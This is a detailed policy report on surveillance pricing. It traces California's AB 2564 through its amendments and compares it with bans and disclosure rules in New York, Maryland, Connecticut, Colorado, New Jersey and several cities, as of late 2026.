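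Kroger said that it does not personalize product prices and uses purchase history only to offer "relevant" discounts, according to *Kroger’s Data Practices Under Fire*, a post by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software. The Consumer Reports findings don't contradict the first claim. They don't show that two Kroger customers saw different shelf prices because of their profiles, or how much more a customer paid because she missed a discount.

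But the second part is an admission that what Kroger customers pay after discounts can depend on their data. AB 2564 would have counted this as surveillance pricing unless the discounts met one of its exemptions. So the Kroger investigation is better evidence of the practice the bill addressed than the Instacart study is. It got less attention from politicians, perhaps because five prices for a dozen eggs are easier to understand than a customer database.

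### The attorney general's inquiry

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own inquiry on 27 January 2026, less than a month before Ward introduced AB 2564. His office sent letters to retail, grocery and hotel businesses with a significant online presence, but did not name them. The office asked the companies how they used shopping and browsing history, location, demographics and inferences about customers to set prices. It also asked about their pricing experiments, what they told customers, and what they were doing to comply with laws on algorithmic pricing, competition and civil rights.

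The California Attorney General's Office's announcement, *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026), cited the Instacart study as one reason to think surveillance pricing might exist. Under the CCPA's "purpose limitation" principle, a business may use personal information only for purposes consistent with what consumers reasonably expect. Bonta argued that a company may break the law if it uses personal information to set individual prices when its customers wouldn't expect that.

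*California Takes Aim at Surveillance Pricing* (2026), by the law firm Fisher Phillips, gives the example of someone who buys a physical product online. She would expect the seller to use and share her name and address, presumably because the product has to reach her. She would be less likely to expect the seller to look up her neighborhood and raise the price. Similarly, the regular Saturday shopper expects a grocery app to remember her past orders so that she can buy the same eggs again, but probably not so that it can charge her $4.79 for them.

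The argument is much weaker for discounts. Kroger promises loyalty members personalized savings in exchange for their data, so a member should expect the store to use her purchases to choose her coupons. She might be surprised to learn that it gives her fewer coupons because she is loyal, but a court would have to decide whether that is a different purpose or part of how the program works.

A company might also change what its customers expect by telling them. If the grocery app clearly announced that it uses past orders to set prices, the regular customer could no longer say she didn't expect it. Bonta's theory would then, much like the FTC's proposed policy, require companies to disclose personal prices but not necessarily to stop charging them. The theory also wouldn't cover random price tests that use no personal information, although his letters asked about experiments. AB 2564 would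 have gone further on both points.

In January, the attorney general said that an existing law might prohibit companies from using data to charge individuals different prices, though no law did so explicitly. That complicates the claim AB 2564's supporters made to the Assembly privacy committee in March that no state or federal law prohibited the practice.

Bonta's office had not announced any result of the pricing inquiry by early December 2026. Its earlier privacy inquiry into streaming services began in January 2024, and the office announced the first settlement, $530,000 from Sling TV, 21 months later. At the same pace, a first settlement over pricing would come in October 2027.

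The California Attorney General's Office announced a $1.8 million settlement with Lyft on 29 October 2026, one day after the FTC ordered the company to explain its prices. The office had accused Lyft of violating the CCPA and California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a business can be sued for breaking other laws. But the case concerned Lyft's failure to let customers opt out of the sale of their data in its app, not how it set fares, according to the office's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026).

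## Laws and bills in other states and in Congress, 2025 to 2026

On 9 May 2025, three days before the California Assembly passed AB 446, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a more modest law that let businesses keep setting personalized prices but required them to tell customers. No state passed a ban that year. Kiowa County Press' *Why surveillance pricing bans are suddenly gaining traction this year* reports that roughly half of the states considered bills on surveillance pricing in 2026.

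By the end of July 2026, the legislatures of Maryland, Connecticut, Colorado, New York and New Jersey had passed bans on surveillance pricing. The governors of Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey signed theirs, and Colorado's governor vetoed his state's. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had not signed hers by mid-November. A California Senate analysis in August counted four states outside California whose legislatures had passed bills, perhaps leaving out Colorado because of the veto.

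### New York's notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act applies to most businesses that sell goods or services in the state. If they use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price, they must display a clear and conspicuous notice with the price. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* gives the wording: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

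New York's notice is the same for discounts and surcharges. In the egg example, the Saturday regular would see it next to her $4.79, and the shopper who had browsed a rival's website would see it next to her $3.99. Neither would learn whether other people paid more or less, or which data the store had used, but the notice would give the regular a reason to check the price while logged out. In its proposed policy of August 2026, the FTC asks for a more specific disclosure.

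New York's law requires the notice only for prices that use data specific to the customer, so a price set purely by chance doesn't need it. If Instacart's account of its price tests is right, the company could have run them there without the notice.

Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* (2026) lists the exceptions. The law doesn't apply to businesses covered by certain insurance or financial laws, or to some offers that give existing subscribers a price below their contract price. Ride-hailing companies don't have to display the notice if they use a customer's location only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration. But a company that charged more because the rider's phone battery was low would have to display it.

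The law also restricts the use of data about race, gender and other protected characteristics in ways that lead to discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice requirement, by seeking a court order and a penalty of $1,000 per violation. She does not have to prove that a missing notice harmed any particular customer, according to BCLP's *New York’s Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms* (2025).

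### The retailers' First Amendment suit

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to block the law before it was due to take effect on 8 July 2025. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the federation said that retailers use purchase histories, online shopping carts and ZIP codes to help customers save money. It called the notice "misleading and ominous". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the suit.

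The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them, but courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose facts to its customers. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, a state can require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. The choice of test can decide the case, because under the stricter test that usually applies to limits on commercial speech, the state would have to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

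The federation argued that the notice was a "misleading and controverted government-scripted opinion" rather than a fact, as quoted in Mass Market Retailers' *Court dismisses NRF challenge to algorithmic pricing disclosure*. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal district court in Manhattan, dismissed the suit on 8 October 2025. He applied the *Zauderer* test and found that the notice was factual, uncontroversial, not unduly burdensome and a reasonable way to inform consumers, who would otherwise not know that a business had used their data.

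He was right about the facts, because the sentence is true whenever the law requires it. The federation's better point is that shoppers may misread the notice. Someone who sees it in capital letters beside a personal discount may conclude that the store is overcharging her, and pay more elsewhere. But the law prescribes only the notice, not the rest of the page, so a retailer could presumably add that the price is a dollar below the shelf price.

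The law took effect on 10 November 2025, though the state had agreed not to enforce it while the suit was before Rakoff. The federation appealed, and its brief of 7 January 2026, *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix*, argues that Rakoff should not have applied *Zauderer* and that it was too early to choose any test. If the federation wins on the second point, the case could go back to him for evidence on how shoppers understand the notice.

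The ruling offers only limited guidance on bans. A ban on surveillance pricing regulates a store's conduct rather than its speech, so a free speech challenge would probably be harder to win. But AB 2564 also required stores to disclose the terms of many personal discounts, and retailers could have challenged that requirement with the same arguments.

### Maryland's grocery law

Governor Wes Moore of Maryland and the state's legislative leaders proposed a ban in January 2026, and Moore signed the Protection From Predatory Pricing Act on 28 April. It took effect on 1 October. According to DLA Piper's *Maryland's dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026), the act bars third-party delivery services, and food retailers with stores of at least 15,000 square feet, from using personal data to charge higher prices to specific consumers or classes of consumers.

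The law calls the practice "dynamic pricing", although it defines the term as a personalized price and doesn't prohibit dynamic pricing in the usual sense.

Maryland's law closely resembles the version of AB 446 that Ward had refused to advance the previous September, including the 15,000-square-foot threshold. Maryland added delivery services, which matters because shoppers had seen the different egg prices on Instacart, not on Safeway's shelves. But the ban applies only to prices set using personal data, so it probably wouldn't cover a random price test.

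The ban applies only to what the law calls "exempt food", presumably the groceries that Maryland exempts from sales tax. It does not apply when consumers consent, according to Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026). A separate rule limits the use of data about protected classes when a business offers, advertises or sells goods and services.

The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group opposed to corporate concentration, called the exception a "consent-based loophole" in *Gov. Polis’s Surveillance Pricing Veto Aligns with Big Tech* (2026). The size of the loophole depends on what counts as consent. If a supermarket could get consent through its loyalty card's sign-up terms, the ban would do little to protect its regular customers, on whom it has the most data.

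The law restricts only higher prices, which leaves another gap. As under the last version of AB 446, a store could inflate its shelf price and send customers coupons of different sizes. Anyone without a coupon would then pay more than before. This is one way the law could become a "recipe for higher shelf prices", a possibility DLA Piper raised in the title of its article.

Maryland lawmakers narrowed the law with several exceptions to protect standard commercial practices and avoid disrupting the industry, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food-Sector Personalized Pricing Law* (2026). Consumer Reports said in its *Statement on the signing of Maryland’s Protection from Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) that industry-backed changes had weakened the bill. It also criticized the enforcement provisions and thought the law was unlikely to protect Marylanders from surveillance pricing.

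Maryland's narrow law didn't stop other states from passing broader bills within weeks.

### Connecticut's wider ban

Connecticut put its ban in a large privacy bill, SB 4, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May 2026. On 4 June he signed a second bill, HB 5563, which amended SB 4. The pricing rules take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Enacts Omnibus Privacy Law* (2026).

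Connecticut's ban covers retail sellers in general and third-party delivery services. ICSC's *Surveillance Pricing Legislation Gains Momentum as States Wrap Up 2026 Sessions* (2026), from a trade group for shopping centers, called this a broad approach. The ban would apply to a furniture store or a pharmacy, while Maryland's would not. Connecticut's law also requires disclosure to customers, as New York's does.

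In *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026), the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) considered the scope and enforcement of Connecticut's law better than those of Maryland's. Consumer Reports agreed that the law was an improvement but saw significant weaknesses. Retail Dive reported that Consumer Reports wanted the state to make clear that consumers could take legal action themselves. Californians had argued over the same question in 2025, when Ward gave up consumers' right to sue for penalties in order to win votes in the Senate.

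### Colorado's veto

Colorado's HB 26-1210 went further than either law. It would have applied to businesses in general, and to wages as well as prices. It would have barred employers from using personal data to work out the lowest wage a particular worker would accept.

Colorado's bill would have prohibited individual prices and wages set with a "price or wage-setting algorithm". Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* (2026) gives the definition as any technology that uses statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to analyze "surveillance data". That data included information about people's characteristics, online behavior or biometrics that a company had obtained by observing them or drawing inferences about them. AB 2564's final text describes pricing software in similar words but does not cover wages.

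Governor Jared Polis vetoed Colorado's surveillance pricing bill on 2 June 2026. His letter, as quoted by Puresource News, objected that the bill would "punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices". He also wrote that it would catch harmless uses of technology that benefit consumers and workers. EPIC, which had testified for the bill, replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill had carefully written exemptions for a long list of discounts.

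Both described the bill accurately. It banned personalized prices, whether high or low, but exempted certain kinds of discounts. A store could keep the exempted discounts but would have to drop a useful one that legislators hadn't thought of. Polis was right that this could discourage some discounts, but legislators could add exemptions. Banning only higher prices, as Maryland did, avoids this problem but leaves the coupon loophole open.

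CalChamber cited the veto in opposing AB 2564 that August, arguing that concerns about accidentally banning discounts had come up in every state that considered such a law and had shaped the results. That fairly described Colorado and Maryland, but by then Connecticut had passed a broader ban, and so had New York's legislature.

### New York's ban and Governor Hochul

New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on 4 June 2026, two days after the Colorado veto. The bill would stop companies from setting prices with data traceable to a person or their device, such as browsing history, income or real-time location. Godoy (2026), in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, called it the strongest move yet by a state against the practice.

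The bill allows discounts for seniors, teachers and other specific groups, and discounts through loyalty programs. If the loyalty exemption covers coupons that a store tailors to each member's purchases, and not only offers open to every member, a supermarket could keep doing most of what Consumer Reports found at Kroger. AB 2564 dealt with this by requiring a store to offer loyalty discounts on equal terms to everyone who met the disclosed conditions.

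Companies would also have to disclose when they use an algorithm for dynamic pricing, which the 2025 law doesn't require.

Campbell (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive* that the New York legislature did not ban electronic shelf labels. A store can therefore still use them to change the price of eggs for all its customers. The bill would prohibit a store from changing the label because it recognized a regular customer, a practice the grocery workers' union feared.

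New York's attorney general, Letitia James, welcomed the passage of the state's bill as a big victory. Grace Gedye, a Consumer Reports policy analyst who had worked on the Instacart study, thought the bill was better than Maryland's and Connecticut's laws but had flaws that legislators should fix later. She expected companies to lobby Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it.

Hochul's office said in June that she was reviewing the bill. Smalley (2026) reported on 13 November, in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, that it was still unsigned. On 23 November, Clark (2026) reported in *Full list* that Hochul had signed 40 more bills and vetoed another 21. Clark's highlights included limits on private real estate listings and protections for car buyers, but not the One Fair Price Act. Clark would probably have highlighted a decision on such a prominent bill, so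 Hochul had most likely not made one yet.

Advocates worry that Hochul could sign the bill and still weaken it. New York governors usually negotiate changes to bills, although Smalley describes a power to amend them unilaterally. The governor agrees to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass certain changes, known as a chapter amendment, early in the next session. Hochul could use one to narrow the list of businesses covered or widen the exemption for loyalty programs.

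### New Jersey and the cities

Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey, who had promised to ban surveillance pricing, signed the Fair Price Protection Act on 23 July 2026. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) called the act one of the nation's strongest bans. By then, others had called New York's bill and Colorado's the strongest.

Press accounts differ on which products New Jersey's law covers. WHYY's *A new consumer law in New Jersey* (2026) reports that companies may not use a customer's location, browsing history or income to help set the price of "merchandise", which would include clothes and televisions. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describes a narrower ban, limited to groceries, that covers data collected online and data from sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in stores.

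New Jersey's law also puts a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). New York's legislature had declined to restrict the labels. The case for the moratorium is weaker than the case for banning surveillance pricing, because evidence is lacking that stores use the labels to set personal prices. The labels can also save employees hours on ordinary price changes. But a one-year pause burdens stores less than a permanent ban would, and it gives regulators time to find out how stores use the labels.

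Seattle's ban on surveillance pricing became law in October 2026. The New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for its own ban on 12 November. The New York measure covers prices online and in stores. It exempts discounts and rewards that are "bona fide", "legitimate and transparent", including loyalty programs, buy-one-get-one-free deals and discounts for veterans and students.

The word "transparent" may be the most important in New York City's bill. Under it, as under the May 2025 version of AB 446, a store could probably comply by announcing a fixed rule for its coupons, but would have more trouble if a machine learning model chose who got them.

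The council cited a whistleblower from a major ride-hailing company who said its app charged riders more for the same trip when their phone batteries were low. If true, this would be a much clearer case of surveillance pricing than the Chicago fares. But it is one person's account, and Smalley notes that public evidence of such pricing is limited.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the council's vote and said that when companies use personal data to set prices, "you only stand to lose". But most customers in the ZipRecruiter experiment gained from personal prices.

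Gedye suggested that companies that have to change their pricing for New York City's eight million people may change it nationwide. Some might do so to save the cost of running two systems or to avoid bad publicity. But software that can adjust prices by location can also turn off personal pricing only for shoppers in New York City, so a local ban doesn't have to change prices elsewhere.

This was the position of the main state and city measures in early December 2026:

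| Measure | Status | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New York's notice law | In force since 10 November 2025 | Most businesses |
| Maryland's ban | In force since 1 October 2026 | Large food stores and delivery services, higher prices only |
| Colorado's ban | Vetoed on 2 June 2026 | Businesses in general, and wages |
| Connecticut's ban | Signed, takes effect on 1 July 2027 | Retail sellers and delivery services |
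| New York's ban | Unsigned as of 13 November 2026 | Companies in general |
| New Jersey's ban | Signed on 23 July 2026 | Merchandise, or only groceries in some accounts |
| New York City's ban | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026 | Companies in the city, online and in stores |

### What a violation costs

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection will be able to fine a company up to $1,000 for each transaction that breaks the city's ban on surveillance pricing, according to Kim (2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). The figure matches the one in New York State's notice law and is far below the $12,500 maximum in the May 2025 version of AB 446.

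A $1,000 fine is still large compared with what a store can gain from one sale. If a supermarket charged its regular customers 40 cents extra for a carton of eggs, one such fine would cancel out the extra revenue from 2,500 cartons. The store would lose money on the practice if the city detected and fully fined more than one in every 2,500 of these sales.

Violations could be difficult to detect because shoppers can rarely tell when a price is personal. An agency would need the store's pricing records, or tests like the Instacart ones that also vary the shoppers' data. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's notice law, so enforcement depends on how much time that office has. Letting consumers sue would add more enforcers, but they would have the same trouble getting evidence, and businesses might settle weak claims to avoid legal costs.

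### Congress

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to prohibit surveillance pricing after the Instacart study came out in December 2025. He cited the study as a reason, according to Consumer Reports' March letter to the California committee. The bill will expire unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on surveillance pricing in the summer of 2026. Novak reported that Republicans and Democrats both expressed concern that the practice was hurting consumers. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "one of the biggest scams in American history". He was especially worried that companies could use AI to find the highest price each consumer would pay.

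Hawley's description goes well beyond the evidence, but it may be close to public opinion. In a poll distributed by the United Food and Commercial Workers, the union that sponsored AB 446, 68 percent of Americans worried that surveillance pricing would raise grocery costs, and 5 percent believed companies used it to lower them.

Both parties are concerned about higher prices, but they might not agree on a law. The hardest question in the states was whether to restrict personal discounts, and Democrats disagreed about it among themselves. Polis, a Democrat, vetoed a bill that Democratic legislators had passed, while the Democratic governors of Connecticut and New Jersey signed their states' bills.

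No federal measure had overridden the state laws by early December 2026. A federal law can do so if Congress states that it replaces state rules, or if a business could not obey both. If Congress passed Gallego's bill, its effect on the state bans would depend on the final wording. Congress could let states keep stricter rules, or it could set one standard for the whole country. A single standard would spare national retailers from following different rules in each state, but a weak one could cancel the stronger state bans.

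The FTC's proposed policy would not override state laws either, because it is not binding. A store could also follow both the policy and a state ban by disclosing any personal prices that the state still allows.

More states are likely to act before Congress does. George Slover, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that he expects legislators in many states to introduce bills when their new sessions begin in early 2027.

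## AB 2564 from February to June 2026

Assemblymember Chris Ward introduced AB 2564 on 20 February 2026, before any state had banned surveillance pricing. His office announced it with the slogan "One product, one price." The original bill set penalties of up to $12,500 per violation. By the end of June it had passed the Assembly and reached the Senate floor, but Ward had removed its entire enforcement section.

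Consumer Reports and TechEquity Action sponsored the bill throughout. In April, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff named Consumer Watchdog, which had also sponsored AB 446, as the third sponsor. By June, the Senate's staff named the California Federation of Labor Unions instead, though Consumer Watchdog still supported the bill. LegiScan lists two coauthors: Senator Aisha Wahab, who had written SB 259, the 2025 bill on online prices, and Assemblymember Ash Kalra, who chaired the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

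### Goods but not services

AB 446 had originally covered every seller of any good or service. AB 2564 covered only the prices that retailers set for goods. It used the definition of a retailer in sales tax law, which means a seller of physical goods. The Assembly's staff had cited five early cases alongside Instacart, but the bill would have reached only Target's app, because hotel rooms, taxi rides and tutoring are not goods.

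Supporters and opponents both kept describing the bill as if it covered services. In Ward's announcement, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports gave hotel booking sites as an example of the problem. CalChamber quoted the definition as applying to "a good or service", and the Senate's staff corrected the quotation in a footnote. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff thought the limit to retailers might make little difference because only retailers set prices, but hotels, airlines and ride-hailing companies set prices too.

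It is less clear whether the bill would have covered Instacart. Unlike Maryland's and Connecticut's laws, AB 2564 did not name delivery services. If Safeway is the seller of the eggs, it might have been responsible for a price test on the app. But at the two Target stores, Instacart had set its own markup without an agreement with Target. The Assembly privacy committee's staff seem to have assumed the bill covered delivery services, since they used one to illustrate the exemption for differences in cost.

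None of the committees' analyses explains why Ward left out services. He probably did so to reduce the number of opponents. Associations of airlines, hotels, bankers and theme parks had opposed AB 446, but none of them was among the 15 groups registered against AB 2564 in March.

### The original penalties

CalMatters reproduces all six versions of the bill. In the first, section 7204 set these rules for enforcement:

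- The attorney general and any district attorney could sue for penalties. So could the city attorneys of San Francisco and of cities with more than 750,000 people, and the lawyers for counties containing such a city. A full-time city prosecutor could sue with the district attorney's consent.
- A retailer that broke the law would owe up to $12,500 per violation, with a separate violation for each consumer or transaction involved.
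- A retailer that broke it intentionally would owe up to three times that penalty, plus all revenue from the violation.
- The court could also order the retailer to stop, or formally declare that it had broken the law.
- A consumer could sue for a court order to stop or remedy a violation, but not for money.
- A prosecutor or consumer who won would recover reasonable legal fees and costs. A retailer that won would not.

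AB 2564 let only public prosecutors seek penalties, a concession Ward had already made on AB 446. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff defended this limit as a compromise. They reasoned that consumers may be the first to notice a violation, but letting them sue for penalties could lead to too many lawsuits.

The maximum penalties were far larger than what a store could gain. If a supermarket charged 20 regular customers $4.79 for eggs instead of $4.39 on each of 50 Saturdays, it would collect an extra $400 from 1,000 sales. If each sale counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $12.5 million. If the store did it intentionally, the maximum would be $37.5 million plus the revenue, which would be $4,790 if "revenue" means everything the customers paid for the eggs.

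The phrase "consumer or transaction" allowed other ways of counting violations. A court that counted customers would find 20. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought a customer who bought five products at personal prices could create five violations in one transaction, so 1,000 such shopping trips would produce 5,000.

| What counts as a violation | Violations | Maximum if unintentional | Maximum if intentional, before revenue |
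|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer | 20 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Each sale | 1,000 | $12.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Each of five products per sale | 5,000 | $62.5 million | $187.5 million |

The bill set no minimum penalty, so a court could have imposed far less. But even the lowest figure in the table is 625 times the store's extra revenue.

The ordinary penalty did not depend on intent, and CalChamber's coalition objected to this. In its example, a store that bought data from another company to check who qualified for a discount could be liable even if it did not know that the company had gathered the data with surveillance technology. The objection is reasonable in general, but the example is a poor one. If the store had disclosed the discount and offered it to everyone who qualified, one of the bill's exemptions would probably have protected it, however the other company got the data.

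CalChamber also warned that a grocer might throw away strawberries about to spoil rather than risk a lawsuit by marking them down. The Judiciary Committee's staff correctly answered that the bill would not apply, because such a markdown depends on the age of the strawberries and not on anyone's data. They added that public prosecutors are overworked and would probably sue only over egregious violations they were fairly sure of proving. That should reassure an honest grocer, but it also means many real violations might have gone unpunished.

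### The March and April amendments

The amendment of 23 March reversed the bill's position on random price tests. The February text excluded discounts for people canceling a membership from surveillance pricing, and also excluded random variations in online prices with the phrase "but does not include". The amendment deleted the "not" in that phrase, so random variations counted as surveillance pricing.

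This probably corrected a typing error rather than changing the policy. The word "but" makes sense only if the bill was meant to treat the two practices differently. Consumer Reports had also helped run the Instacart study, and would be unlikely to sponsor a bill that exempted the tests it had just exposed. But the committees' analyses do not explain the change.

The same amendment removed the words "Notwithstanding any other law" from the start of the exemptions. With those words in place, a retailer might have argued that a discount the bill allowed was also exempt from other laws, such as those against discrimination.

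On 16 April, Ward replaced the long list of officials who could seek penalties with a shorter one: the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel. The Judiciary Committee's staff had proposed this as a way to update the language while achieving "the same effect", but it gave lawyers for smaller cities and counties the power to seek penalties and removed that power from district attorneys. A deputy district attorney from San Diego County had helped bring the California case against Target, so the new list left out officials with relevant experience. The omission of district attorneys may have been an oversight.

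Neither amendment changed the term "electronic surveillance technology". The bill covered only personal information collected with such technology, and CalChamber's coalition objected that the bill gave examples, such as sensors and cameras, without defining the term. The coalition compared this to defining "pets" as including dogs and cats, which leaves it unclear whether birds count. The staff replied that lists of examples are common in laws about changing technology.

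The coalition was wrong that the bill gave only examples, because the bill also described tools capable of gathering personal information about a consumer. But that description fits almost any computer, so the term excluded very little, perhaps only what a shop assistant remembers about a regular customer.

The Judiciary Committee's staff also pointed out a possible loophole in existing law. The CCPA lets a business charge customers different prices based on the value of their data to the business. For example, a grocery app might take $2 a month off the bills of customers who let it keep their purchase histories, if those histories are worth about that much to the store. The staff worried that this rule might inadvertently authorize surveillance pricing if the business disclosed it. That reading seems strained, since paying a customer for her data is different from using it to find out that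 she will pay more. Still, a retailer could make the argument in court, and AB 2564 would have made it much harder to win.

### Through the Assembly

The bill passed every vote it faced from March to June:

| Date | Vote | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Assembly privacy committee | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 April | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 14 May | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 10 | 4 | 1 |
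| 27 May | Full Assembly | 42 | 21 | 17 |
| 22 June | Senate privacy committee | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on 29 April. The committee's staff expected two kinds of cost, both from enforcing the bill. The state Department of Justice would have to investigate retailers' pricing systems and take some retailers to court, and the courts would have to hear the cases, at about $1,000 per courtroom hour. The staff gave no total, but called both costs potentially significant and noted that penalties might offset some of the department's spending.

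The committee released the bill two weeks later without amending it. Kiowa County Press reports that the Legislature's appropriations committees effectively killed a quarter of the bills before them.

The bill had less support on the Assembly floor than the committee votes had suggested. Six of the 17 members who did not vote on 27 May had voted for it in committee: Lisa Calderon, Jacqui Irwin, Maggy Krell, Tina McKinnor, Diane Papan and José Solache. Their votes would have given Ward 48 instead of 42. The record does not show which members were absent and which chose not to vote. But all 17 were Democrats, like Ward, and some may have been willing to let the bill advance without wanting to vote for it on the floor.

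### June in the Senate

In the Senate, the bill had to pass the Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies and Consumer Protection and then the Judiciary Committee. Ward canceled the first hearing, planned for 15 June, and the privacy committee heard the bill a week later.

Its staff cited a poll by Data for Progress and Groundwork Collaborative, one of the groups behind the Instacart study. In the poll, 76 percent of Americans supported efforts to end surveillance pricing, and 72 percent of voters said they would accept smaller discounts on average if every customer was offered the same price. The second figure is more useful because the question included a drawback of the ban as well as its appeal, though people may be less willing to give up discounts when they shop than when they answer a poll.

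In the spring, Chamber of Progress had told the Assembly that there was no conclusive evidence that companies used data to charge individuals more. It now agreed before the Senate committee that nobody should pay more because of their personal data, but said businesses overwhelmingly used the data for discounts. This narrowed the disagreement to whether a ban should cover personal discounts.

The committee passed the bill on 22 June by 5 votes to 2, the smallest possible majority of its nine members. Senator Thomas Umberg and the chair, Christopher Cabaldon, did not vote.

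Two days later, Ward amended the bill and deleted all of section 7204. The June text no longer contains the April text's penalties, the prosecutors' power to seek them or the consumer's right to a court order. The Assembly's staff later summarized the change as "Remove enforcement from the bill". Ward also deleted section 7209, which had stated that the bill's penalties were in addition to any under other laws.

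A supermarket that overcharged its regular customers for eggs would still have been breaking the law, but the bill no longer included a penalty. Anyone who wanted to stop the store would have had to sue under another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law.

The same amendment exempted licensed car dealers that tell customers the total price as another state law requires. It also exempted discounts that are open to the public and apply automatically to every relevant purchase.

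On 25 June the Senate Judiciary Committee postponed its hearing on AB 2564. The bill left the committee the same day without a vote and went straight to the Senate floor.

Neither the log of actions nor the committees' analyses explain why the penalties were removed. Senate staff marked the bill as fiscal in their analysis for the 22 June hearing, but not in their next one, dated 1 July. Removing the penalties almost certainly explains this change, because all the costs that Assembly staff had listed came from enforcement. Without the fiscal label, AB 2564 did not go to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which had narrowed AB 446 to grocery stores.

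It is reasonable to infer that Ward removed the penalties for this purpose, because less than ten months earlier he had shelved a bill over that committee's amendments. The deletion may also explain why the bill left the Senate Judiciary Committee. In April, staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee had described enforcement as particularly relevant to their committee, and without it the Senate committee had much less to review.

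Ward may also have hoped the change would weaken the opposition, which had complained about lawsuits since 2025. But all 19 groups that opposed the bill on 22 June, including the Civil Justice Association of California, were still on the Senate's list of opponents on 17 August. The change could still have reassured individual senators, whose views do not appear on such lists.

AB 2564 still covered nearly all retailers but now had no penalties of its own. Ward had made roughly the opposite compromise from the one he refused in 2025, when the last version of AB 446 kept penalties but covered only large grocery stores. AB 2564 was ready for a Senate vote on 29 June and stayed on the floor until August.

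## The final text of August 2026 and the dispute over discounts

AB 2564 was pending on the Senate floor through July while business groups argued that it would end ordinary discounts. Ward rewrote it on 17 August and again on 21 August, and the Senate passed the second version. The ban is one short sentence in that version, and most of the rest describes prices and discounts that retailers could keep.

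### What changed in August

The versions on CalMatters show what each rewrite did. On 17 August, Ward:

- limited the ban on personal prices to those a retailer sets with some kind of data processing
- excluded price differences that arise from bidding or negotiation
- allowed discounts on goods left in an online shopping cart, and credit decisions based on credit reports
- let a retailer that offers a discount only in its stores post the terms there instead of on its website

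On 21 August, he:

- deleted the term "electronic surveillance technology"
- allowed discounts for former members, past purchases, saved items and first visits to a website
- put stricter conditions on cart discounts
- let retailers keep the terms of some online loyalty discounts behind a log-in page
- added veterans to the list of groups that could get discounts, which had named only "active or retired military personnel"
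- stated that the bill did not limit consumers' rights under other laws

Most of these changes favored retailers, but deleting "electronic surveillance technology" could only widen the ban. The June text applied only to prices based on information collected with such technology. After the deletion, information from a paper form counted too. The Orange County Business Council (2026) correctly wrote that the deletion did not materially narrow the bill, because the old definition had never excluded much. CalChamber's complaint that the term was vague therefore led to a slightly broader bill. The Senate staff analysis of 31 August still included that complaint, ten days after the term was deleted.

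### What the ban covered

A price had to meet two conditions to count as surveillance pricing. The retailer had to offer or set a customized price on a good for a specific consumer or group, based at least partly on personal information, including information bought from another company. The retailer also had to determine the price at least partly with technology that uses "statistical modeling, data analytics, artificial intelligence, or other data processing techniques".

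The technology condition excluded very little, since even a checkout that scans a loyalty card and takes off a dollar is processing data. It would mainly have protected discounts given by hand, such as when a butcher recognizes a regular customer and takes a dollar off.

That partly answers a question the San Francisco Chamber of Commerce raised in *Voicing Concerns re* (2026), a July letter to the city's Board of Supervisors, about whether a neighborhood store could still send a personalized coupon to a regular customer. The store probably could if the owner chose the customer from memory, but if marketing software chose her, the store would have needed one of the exemptions, because the bill had no general exemption for small businesses.

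The bill still didn't define "customized", an omission CalChamber had already complained about in AB 446. Suppose a supermarket chain's website shows each visitor the price of eggs at her nearest store. Her location determines the price she sees, but everyone who shops at that store pays the same. A court would have had to decide whether this was a customized price for a group or just a local price.

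Random variations in online prices counted as a separate kind of surveillance pricing, whether or not the retailer used personal information or a model.

Three kinds of price fell outside the definition altogether:

- **Public sales.** The price had to be lower than the "bona fide market price", open to everyone on the same terms, set without personal information and applied automatically. An ordinary sale like this is hardly a customized price anyway, so the exclusion mostly served to reassure retailers.
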